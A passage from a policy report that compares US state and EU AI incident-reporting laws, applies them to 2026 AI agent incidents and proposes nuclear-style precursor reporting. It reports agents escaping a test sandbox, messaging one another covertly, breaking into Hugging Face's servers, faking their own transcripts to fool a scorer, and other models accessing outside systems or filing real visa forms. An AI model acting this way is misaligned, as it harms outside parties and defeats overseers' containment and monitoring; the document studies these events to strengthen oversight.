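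| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Rulemaking power | Cal OES may designate equivalent federal rules | The office may make rules, including for follow-up reports | The agency sets up the reporting channel in consultation with the Attorney General |

The shorter deadline is the biggest difference for developers. In the chemical plant example, a report would be due in New York and Illinois by about 6 March, 12 days before the one in California. A company that has already reported to two states will have little reason to delay its report to California, so 72 hours may become the normal deadline for all three.

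New York also closed a loophole. Under the memo that Hochul issued in December, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, the 72 hours started once a developer had determined that an incident had occurred, so a company could have delayed its report by delaying that decision. Under the final law, as the legislative tracking service PolicyRisk summarises it, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the 72 hours.

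A report in New York must contain the same four items as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York's office can add to them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, emphasises that the office can make rules, and PolicyRisk gives follow-up reports after an incident as an example of what it could require. If the office uses that power, New York might learn the causes of incidents, which California's form leaves out. Large developers must pay assessments towards the office's costs. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. The state's first anonymised annual report is due in 2028, a year after California's.

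Illinois requires developers to report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' description of the law. The agency can respond to a danger and the Attorney General can go to court, so the same report is used both to alert the state and to hold the developer accountable. A developer's lawyers may write more guardedly as a result.

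Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require independent audits of large developers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the audit and framework provisions take effect in a second phase, after January 2027. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), many of the law's main obligations start in 2028. The reporting duty appears to take effect in the first phase.

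John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This argument applies better to the published frameworks than to the incident reports, which the public cannot read.

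### Federal equivalents and pre-emption

SB 53 lets a developer meet California's reporting duty by following a federal standard instead. Cal OES must first adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The developer must then declare to Cal OES that it intends to follow the federal standard. It complies with the California duty as long as it meets that standard, and violates California law if it does not. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the document no longer qualifies.

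The federal document does not have to require developers to report to California. If every developer chose the federal route, Cal OES might receive almost no reports and have little to put in its annual summary. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's law has a similar provision, with its new office making the designation.

In October 2026, three federal agencies published a possible candidate, a set of voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The document's voluntary status would not rule it out, since SB 53 accepts guidance and makes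 it binding on any developer that opts in.

Equivalence is harder to show. The federal definition is stricter than California's in that it includes events without injury. But it concerns training and evaluation, whereas SB 53 also covers models in public use. It also excludes incidents caused mainly by an outside attacker, which would leave out most thefts of weights. Cal OES would probably need a second federal document to fill these gaps. The White House's AI task force may produce one. It has told developers to disclose incidents immediately and has put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

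Federal pre-emption would go further, because it would override the state duties whether or not the states agreed. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a military contract could in theory keep some incidents from being reported to Cal OES.

Attempts to pre-empt state AI laws have so far not removed the reporting duties. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the large budget law of 2025, originally included a bar on state AI rules, but Congress removed it before passing the law. The Trump administration then turned to an executive order to curb state lawmaking, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). An executive order cannot repeal state laws, though it can direct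 federal agencies to challenge them.

The more serious prospect is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill released in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would turn the three states' common approach into a single national framework and pre-empt other state law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), offers a reason the states' version might survive in federal law. The most demanding state bills failed, and the modest ones that passed mostly mirror what companies already do. If Congress copied the reporting duty as it stands, developers would report to one federal agency instead of three states, but still mostly only after someone had been hurt.

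## How the definitions handled the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, but California officials concluded that the company did not have to report it to the state. Over the next three months, the public learned of more incidents, involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Few of them clearly fit either legal definition.

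### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. For each task, they had to break into software and bring back hidden data as proof. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers, to measure the models' full ability. It had also cut the sandbox off from the internet, except through an internal service that fetched software packages.

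Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but the agents found flaws in the package service that let them leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

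On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. Over the next two days, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

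OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to look up solutions, but outside investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Many agents already had the right answer but expected the scorer to reject it because they had cheated to get it. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not help them.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. By then, the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI linked the two events the next day and disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July.

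OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity crashed the package service. The security team repaired it and let testing resume, but the people in charge did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

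### What the outside investigators could examine

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI research organisations, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

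The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they worked through about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. They could examine what the agents did, how they worked together, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They agreed not to examine:

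- how the behaviour arose during training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident and planned to prevent another.

The dates also excluded the signs in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they point out in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings.

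The resulting account covers the agents in detail but includes little about the company. An official who wanted to know why the May warning went no further would have to rely on OpenAI's version. OpenAI concedes that it escalated early warnings poorly, but no outsider has checked the extent of the failure.

### The state definition

Shortly after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked whether the intrusion met the state definition of a critical safety incident (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). They found that three of the four kinds of incident did not apply, because those three require more harm than had occurred.

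The theft or alteration of model weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and OpenAI has not said that the agents took any weights. Loss of control must also cause death or bodily injury to count. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for 11 days before it noticed, which most people would call a loss of control, but they did not physically hurt anyone.

The agents' behaviour fits the law's definition of a catastrophic risk more closely in one respect. The law's list of dangerous conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the agents arguably did both. But a catastrophic risk must also involve casualties or property damage on a far larger scale than anyone has reported at Hugging Face.

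The remaining kind of incident, deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, is the only one that requires no harm. Arnold and Llerena thought the intrusion might meet some of the law's conditions for this kind, but probably not all.

In July they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence is stronger now. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands. These were small experiments, and the agents were trying to fool the test's scorer. But OpenAI would also read the transcripts to find out what its agents had done, so faking them comes close to subverting its monitoring. A developer could still argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor.

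Sources also disagree about the exclusion for evaluations. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. ExploitGym tests whether a model can hack a target in a closed environment, and its designers did not set out to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. The narrower reading fits the wording better, because the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". It might cover an Anthropic test in April, in which a researcher challenged an early version of the Mythos model to break out of an isolated system. Even there, the model went further than the researcher had asked.

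The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI also increase what an agent could do, and that this intrusion was far from causing mass injury. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. After saying that in public, the company would find it awkward to deny that the risk had materially increased, though it could reply that the incident revealed a risk without increasing it.

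Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The findings on faked transcripts came out 16 days later. Cal OES did not change its position when Mission Local asked about the case in September. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so a similar intrusion would raise the same doubts there once their laws take effect.

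Arnold and Llerena object that these laws require a developer to report only once it knows that a model deceived it or has become more dangerous, although officials want the report in order to find that out. Investigators found the faked transcripts, for example, only by searching very long records with the help of AI agents, which they admit were often unreliable. A developer that searches less thoroughly may never discover that it had something to report.

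A report to California would probably have added little to what the public learned about this intrusion. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to file one, two weeks after it disclosed the intrusion publicly. Arnold and Llerena wanted much more information than California's short form requires, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether it had seen similar behaviour before and what it would change before restarting the tests. OpenAI has since answered several of these questions voluntarily. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, which may produce more answers.

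### The EU definition

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face intrusion. The law may not have required this, since a company unsure of its duty may report to be safe, especially once the event is public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the intrusion was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

Both conclusions are plausible under the four harms in the EU definition. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined and that industry had widely criticised them. The intrusion caused no known death or injury. The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. Even if a regulator counted the platform as critical infrastructure, the disruption would have to be irreversible, and Hugging Face stopped it within days. Serious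 property damage would also be hard to show, because the agents mostly copied data, and a company can replace stolen credentials and rebuild servers.

There is a better argument based on the private data. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so if the agents took personal information, they may have caused a breach of the laws that protect it. Such a breach would meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, read literally. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems proposes a stricter test that requires significant interference with rights on a large scale, and "limited private data" may not meet it.

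OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A several-day attack on another company's servers seems to qualify, although a breach alone is not one of the Act's four harms.

A similar intrusion could fall outside the definitions. If the agents had read only technical files on Hugging Face's servers, the data protection argument for reporting would not apply. If OpenAI had stopped them as soon as they reached the internet, there would have been no harm to report. OpenAI staff saw an agent online in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, but neither the EU nor the state definition clearly required a report of this warning.

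### Does the AI Act cover tests before release?

OpenAI may have had a broader defence in EU law. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argued in October that this exclusion put the incidents beyond the Act's reach. The intrusion happened during an internal test, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

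The Act's explanation of the reporting duty, however, refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and "development" would mean little here if it excluded all testing. Some of the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Wijk and colleagues describe as publicly deployed. If Sol was already on the EU market in early July, a test of it was not a test before release. The Commission could also argue that the test moved into real-world conditions when the agents reached the internet, but this argument is weaker because "real-world conditions" seems to describe planned trials rather than accidents.

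The disagreement is over whether the exemption covers only the test or also its effects on outsiders. Lawmakers had good reason to let researchers experiment without first filing paperwork, but that reason less obviously justifies excusing a developer from reporting an experiment that damages someone else's servers. Still, the text exempts the activity and does not address what happens if it goes wrong, so a developer's lawyers could reasonably argue that the exemption covers the damage too.

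A broad exemption would leave out the models that officials know least about. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had not applied the monitoring it used for many other training runs and internal agents. If the exemption covers everything until release, a developer could have several similar accidents with an unreleased model and report none of them to the AI Office.

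### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission had started to ask questions but had not opened a formal case by 6 December 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests went to the developers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

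On 14 October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Press accounts date the requests about the hacks to October. It is unclear whether these were a second round or the August requests, which became known only in October.

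On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

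They also said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks as well as report serious incidents, so the Commission could fine OpenAI for assessing the dangers of its tests badly without deciding whether the Hugging Face intrusion was a serious incident. Other developers would then learn more about how to run a test than about what to report afterwards. The research exemption could block a case on either duty, because it is an exemption from the whole Act.

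### RubyGems, a German website and other developers' agents

OpenAI did not report two other incidents from May to the AI Office. In one, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry where programmers share software. Independent security researchers revealed the incident in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw.

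According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. The headline describes this as a failure to make a report required by EU rules. The article is more cautious, noting that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. RubyGems involved none of the four harms if OpenAI's account is right, so the company had nothing to report. Even if the researchers are right, an attempted intrusion may not count unless it led to one of those harms.

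In the other incident, agents took over a German-language website and used it as a message board. Reuters linked the website to OpenAI. The owner suffered an intrusion, but it is hard to call that serious property damage if the site can be restored, and nobody has reported a death, an injury or a large-scale breach of rights. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since it had reported only the worst of its known cases. That reading may well be legally correct. In early September the Commission urged developers to take incident reporting seriously, and OpenAI has since adopted an internal policy for reporting such behaviour faster.

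The state definition excludes these incidents more clearly, because they injured nobody. They could qualify only as deception, and the public evidence does not suggest that either demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe. The same is probably true of an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 20 July, the day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. Another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and OpenAI paused the model.

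Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission is asking about this case as well as the Hugging Face intrusion. This case raises the same problem as that intrusion, since the model harmed outsiders during an internal test but apparently did not cause death, injury or lasting disruption. Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Meta has also disclosed that its AI systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic incident, the Meta incident or the German website.

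In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real form instead. According to Hoefer, the department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the episode to the US government voluntarily. The episode appears to have caused no harm that would count under either definition, even though the model took official actions that nobody had requested.

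Most of these incidents came to light because a company chose to disclose them or outsiders found them, so there may be others that are still unknown to the public. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such events. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation even when a company does report, so the AI Office may have to rely on the company's account or use its own powers to check it.

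### The case for narrow definitions

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the state did not mean SB 53, the California law, to cover every security incident at an AI company. This aim is reasonable. Like other large companies, AI developers deal with stolen passwords, fraudulent emails and attempted break-ins, most of which reveal nothing about the dangers of AI. A state office that received reports of them all would need many more staff and might overlook an important one. Other laws already cover some of these incidents. California, for instance, requires companies to disclose certain breaches of personal data.

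A definition based on injury or death is also easy to apply. Engineers can usually tell whether somebody has been hurt, but they could argue for weeks about whether an agent deceived them. Companies might also test their models less thoroughly if every escape from a sandbox brought an official inquiry. When a model escapes during a test, its developer at least learns of a weakness before release.

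The defence is weaker for the Hugging Face intrusion than for an ordinary cyberattack on a developer, because OpenAI's own models attacked another company. A rule could require developers to report unauthorised intrusions by their models without making them report every fraudulent email. It would have covered the intrusions at Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's model entered, and probably the German website incident, but not a burglary at OpenAI's offices.

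Arnold and Llerena accept part of the case for narrow definitions. They would keep narrow definitions for demanding disclosures and use a wider one for reports that take little effort to write. They would give companies more time to report most incidents, including those like the Hugging Face incident, and let them combine or anonymise some reports so that careful testing does not count against them. They also want agencies to have limited power to revise the list of reportable events, because an event that is surprising this year may be routine and well understood in a few years. The governor's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but only the legislature can widen the definition.

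The table compares the main incidents. Cal OES is the only authority that has given a view on a legal result, and only for the Hugging Face incident. The other legal results are uncertain.

| Event | Known harm | State definition | EU definition | Reported to an authority | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Private data taken and servers compromised | Below the threshold, according to Cal OES | Arguably reportable, but lawyers dispute whether the Act covers internal tests | Yes, to the AI Office | Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and OpenAI its role on 21 July |
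| OpenAI agents target RubyGems, May | Disputed | Probably not reportable | Unclear, no listed harm established | No formal report to the AI Office | Independent security researchers, September |
| OpenAI agents take over a German website, May | Unauthorised use of the site | Not reportable | Unclear, probably no listed harm | Not to the AI Office | Reuters |
| Anthropic model enters three organisations | Unauthorised access | Not reportable | Disputed, partly because it happened in testing | Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily | Anthropic |
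| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications, May and August | None known | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Yes, to the US government, voluntarily | Anthropic, October |
| Google model enters three companies | Unauthorised access | Probably not reportable | Unclear, for the same reasons as Anthropic's | No report made public | Google, 18 September |
| Meta systems enter outside organisations | Unauthorised access | Not reportable | Unclear | No report made public | Meta |

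## Reporting events that harmed no one

Most of the AI agent incidents of 2026 fell outside the legal definitions because they caused none of the listed harms. US nuclear plants must report many events that cause no harm, because the NRC relies mainly on condition triggers, which apply whether or not anyone is hurt.

### What a nuclear plant must report

The table lists the non-emergency events that require a telephone call under 10 CFR 50.72, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule on immediate notification, as reproduced in the eCFR. The frequencies are averages based on data from 2000 to 2022 in the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, which accompanies a draft rule that NRC staff submitted in 2024. The last column shows what the draft proposes for each call.

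| Event | Call within | Calls a year per 100 reactors | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant departs from its operating limits to deal with an emergency | 1 hour | 0.5 | Keep |
| Operating limits force the plant to shut down | 4 hours | 17 | Keep |
| Emergency cooling water enters the reactor system, or should have | 4 hours | 5 | Drop |
| Protection system shuts down a running reactor | 4 hours | 47 | Keep |
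| Plant plans a news release or notifies another agency about a safety matter | 4 hours | 53 | Drop |
| Main safety barriers seriously degraded | 8 hours | 14 | Keep |
| Plant in a condition that its safety analysis did not cover | 8 hours | 26 | Keep |
| A listed safety system, such as an emergency generator, starts on a real signal | 8 hours | 48 | Drop |
| A fault could have prevented shutdown, cooling, containment of radioactivity or control of an accident | 8 hours | 74 | Drop |
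| Major loss of instruments or communications needed in an emergency | 8 hours | 78 | Drop |
| Contaminated person taken to an outside hospital | 8 hours | 3 | Drop |

These add up to about 365 calls a year per 100 reactors. Only three of them concern a contaminated person going to hospital. A news release may follow a death at the plant, but none of the other categories depends on an injury. If the NRC had required reports only when someone was harmed, it would have received very few of these calls.

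Some reportable conditions are easy to miss from outside the plant. If the control room loses a large share of its instruments, the plant must report it by phone within eight hours, even if the reactor is running normally, because the operators might not notice if something went wrong. The duty to report emergency cooling also applies when water should have flowed but didn't.

The rule treats tests more precisely than the AI laws do. A plant does not have to call the regulator when a safety system starts as part of a "pre-planned sequence during testing", but the exemption covers only the planned sequence. The same exemption would cover the attacks on practice targets inside the sandbox in OpenAI's hacking exercise, but not the attack on Hugging Face. Lawmakers could settle much of the argument about the AI Act's research exemption with similar wording.

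After the first call, a plant must immediately report any worsening while the event lasts, the results of its assessments and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". The NRC can also require the plant to keep the telephone line open.

The written report under 10 CFR 50.73, due within 60 days of discovery, covers many of the same events and adds others, such as a single cause that disables two independent parts of a safety system or one part in each of several systems, and operation outside the plant's licensed limits, apart from minor breaches. According to the eCFR, plants must report an event from the three years before its discovery "regardless of the significance" of the component that started it. The plant must describe how it found each fault and which other equipment could have done the failed component's job. The NRC can demand more information about an unusually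 complex or significant event.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

The accident at Three Mile Island followed a near miss that should have served as a warning. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The valve was meant to release steam if the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose too high, and then close. Because it stayed open, cooling water escaped and the pressure fell. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water.

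As the pressure dropped, some of the remaining water boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the tank where the plant measured its level. The reading rose, so the operators wrongly thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open and closed a second valve to stop the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so it was producing little heat, and the fuel was not damaged and no one was hurt.

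Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, recognised the danger. In February 1978, one of them, Bert Dunn, warned colleagues that at full power the same sequence could have uncovered the reactor core and damaged the fuel. He wanted the company to tell its customers when operators could safely cut back the pumps. Others in the company worried that the new instructions might cause a different problem, and nobody settled the question. An NRC official and an engineer at another electricity company, the Tennessee Valley Authority, had separately identified the same risk of operators misreading the gauge.

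None of this reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who ran a reactor from the same designer. On 28 March 1979, their relief valve stuck open with the plant near full power. The gauge misled them in the same way, and they cut back the emergency pumps. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, found that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had both investigated Davis-Besse, but neither had told other plants what their operators should do.

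A reporting duty alone would not have prevented the accident, because the NRC already knew about Davis-Besse. It had no routine way to tell that this event mattered far more than the many others plants reported. The NRC began to build one in the year of the accident.

### Putting a number on a near miss

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core. Analysts screen plants' written reports and examine the more serious ones. They treat equipment that failed as certain to fail and give equipment that worked its usual chance of failing. From these figures they calculate the *conditional core damage probability*, the probability that such an event would go on to damage the core.

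An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million. The NRC calls it a significant precursor if the probability is at least 1 in 1,000.

On the storm night, the station lost its connection to the grid and only one of its two diesel generators started. Suppose that three things would still have had to go wrong before the fuel overheated, with these invented probabilities:

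- the second generator fails: 0.02
- a steam-driven pump, which does not need mains power, also fails: 0.05
- staff fail to reconnect a working power supply in time: 0.2

The conditional core damage probability is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. The storm night is therefore a precursor, though not a significant one. If both generators had been available, both would have had to fail. That adds another factor of 0.02 and gives a probability of 4 in a million, so the faulty generator made core damage 50 times more likely.

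The calculation assumes that the failure of one generator does not make the failure of the other more likely. But engineers traced the fault to a relay, and the second generator may contain the same model of relay. If that raises its chance of failure to 0.2, the result becomes 0.002, or 1 in 500, which makes the storm night a significant precursor. This is one reason the written report has to give the cause and the component's model.

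The NRC can also make this calculation when there has been no storm. Suppose the first generator had an unnoticed fault for three months and would have failed if needed, but the plant never lost grid power. If a plant loses grid power about 0.03 times a year, the chance of a loss in that period is 0.0075. The faulty generator adds 0.000196 to the probability of core damage if grid power is lost. Multiplying the two gives an increase of about 1.5 in a million, just enough for the fault to qualify as a precursor.

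Some conditions that harm no one are much more dangerous than others. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The lining held, but the NRC estimated that the condition had raised the probability of core damage by about 6 in 1,000.

### What an AI version would need

A similar duty for AI developers would start with a list of safeguards. Three obvious ones are containment, which keeps an agent inside its sandbox; monitoring, which shows staff what the agent is doing; and shutdown, which lets staff stop it. For each safeguard, the table gives an example of an event that would defeat it. It also includes an event that would defeat several at once.

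| Safeguard | Reportable event | Closest nuclear duty |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | An agent reaches a network or computer outside its sandbox without permission | Seriously degraded barrier, 8 hours |
| Monitoring | An agent runs unwatched because a monitor is off, blind or deceived | Major loss of emergency instruments, 8 hours |
| Shutdown | Staff cannot stop an agent, or cannot find all its running copies | Fault that could have prevented shutdown, 8 hours |
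| Several at once | One flaw or stolen password gets past two safeguards | Single cause disabling two parts of a safety system, written report in 60 days |

Under the first row, OpenAI would have had only hours to report the agent that its staff saw online in late May. A report might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but an official could have asked how the agent got out and whether others could do the same.

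Ranking these events by probability, as the NRC does, would be much harder. Suppose that an agent has escaped. Let *m* be the chance that monitoring misses it, *s* the chance that staff fail to stop it in time after an alarm, and *h* the chance that it does catastrophic harm if nobody stops it. The conditional probability of catastrophe is then:

*h* × (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*)

If *s* is 0.1, an optimist might put *m* at 0.05 and *h* at 1 in a million, which gives about 1 in 7 million, well below the nuclear threshold for a precursor. A pessimist might put *m* at 0.5 and *h* at 1 in 100, which gives about 1 in 180, well above the threshold for a significant precursor. Nobody has the data to say which estimate is closer to the truth, so for now the formula cannot separate important escapes from trivial ones.

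Engineers know how often diesel generators fail because plants test them regularly and have run similar machines for decades. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a failure rate measured on one model may not hold for the next. Developers could still collect better data by staging escapes in a closed environment and counting how many their monitors catch, or by recording how many agent runs occur for each failure.

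Assuming that failures are independent is also less safe with AI agents. Unlike a generator, an agent may search for a way past its safeguards. OpenAI's agents shared their escape method with one another, so multiplying each agent's chance of escaping would have badly underestimated the danger. If the monitor is a model with similar training, it may have the same blind spots as the agent, so their failures may not be independent either.

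However, a regulator does not need probabilities to require reports. It can require a report whenever an AI agent defeats a listed safeguard and ask, as the NRC does in its written reports, what else could have served the same purpose. The answers would also provide some of the data that a precursor programme for AI would need. INES, the public severity scale for nuclear events, already rates some events by the safeguards that remained.

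### Ortega's proposed incident regime

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, defines an incident differently. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that each developer write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. This is a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. An incident is then any event that weakens one of the claims.

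For instance, a developer may claim that its model cannot help someone with technical skills but no security training find and exploit software flaws. If such a person uses the model to break into a company, the break-in weakens that claim, and the developer must report it even if the intruder does no damage.

The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response if necessary. It could then investigate the cause, with extensive access to test the system and some access to its internal workings. If it found a weakness, it could require every relevant developer to improve its security and safety procedures. After Davis-Besse, an agency using that power would have required Three Mile Island to change its operators' instructions.

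Ortega bases each part of the proposal on existing US rules for nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. He calls these sectors "security-critical" because an accident or attack could kill thousands of people within months. For nuclear power, he cites a 1975 NRC report that put the worst case at 3,000 deaths soon after an accident and up to 60,000 later deaths from cancer. He argues that AI may soon pose threats on a similar scale, so these sectors' rules are promising templates. The rules have clear criteria for incidents and include near misses or early signs of harm.

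The comparison supports a low reporting threshold better than it supports this definition. If an accident could kill thousands, it makes sense to look for warnings before anyone dies, whatever the technology. But two technologies that could kill similar numbers of people may need different methods of finding those warnings. The closest nuclear counterpart to Ortega's definition is the duty to report a condition that the safety analysis did not cover. Nuclear plant operators can apply that duty because they have a detailed, regulator-reviewed analysis of how the reactor should behave. A national security case for an AI model would rest on much less settled science.

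The developer would also write the case, so it would influence what it later had to report. If it claims only that its model is "reasonably secure", few events will clearly weaken the claim. A developer that makes specific, testable claims would have to report more often than a vaguer competitor, unless the agency can reject weak cases. The definition could also cover too much because, read literally, it includes even a slight weakening of a claim. A published trick for getting round a model's refusals might have to be reported.

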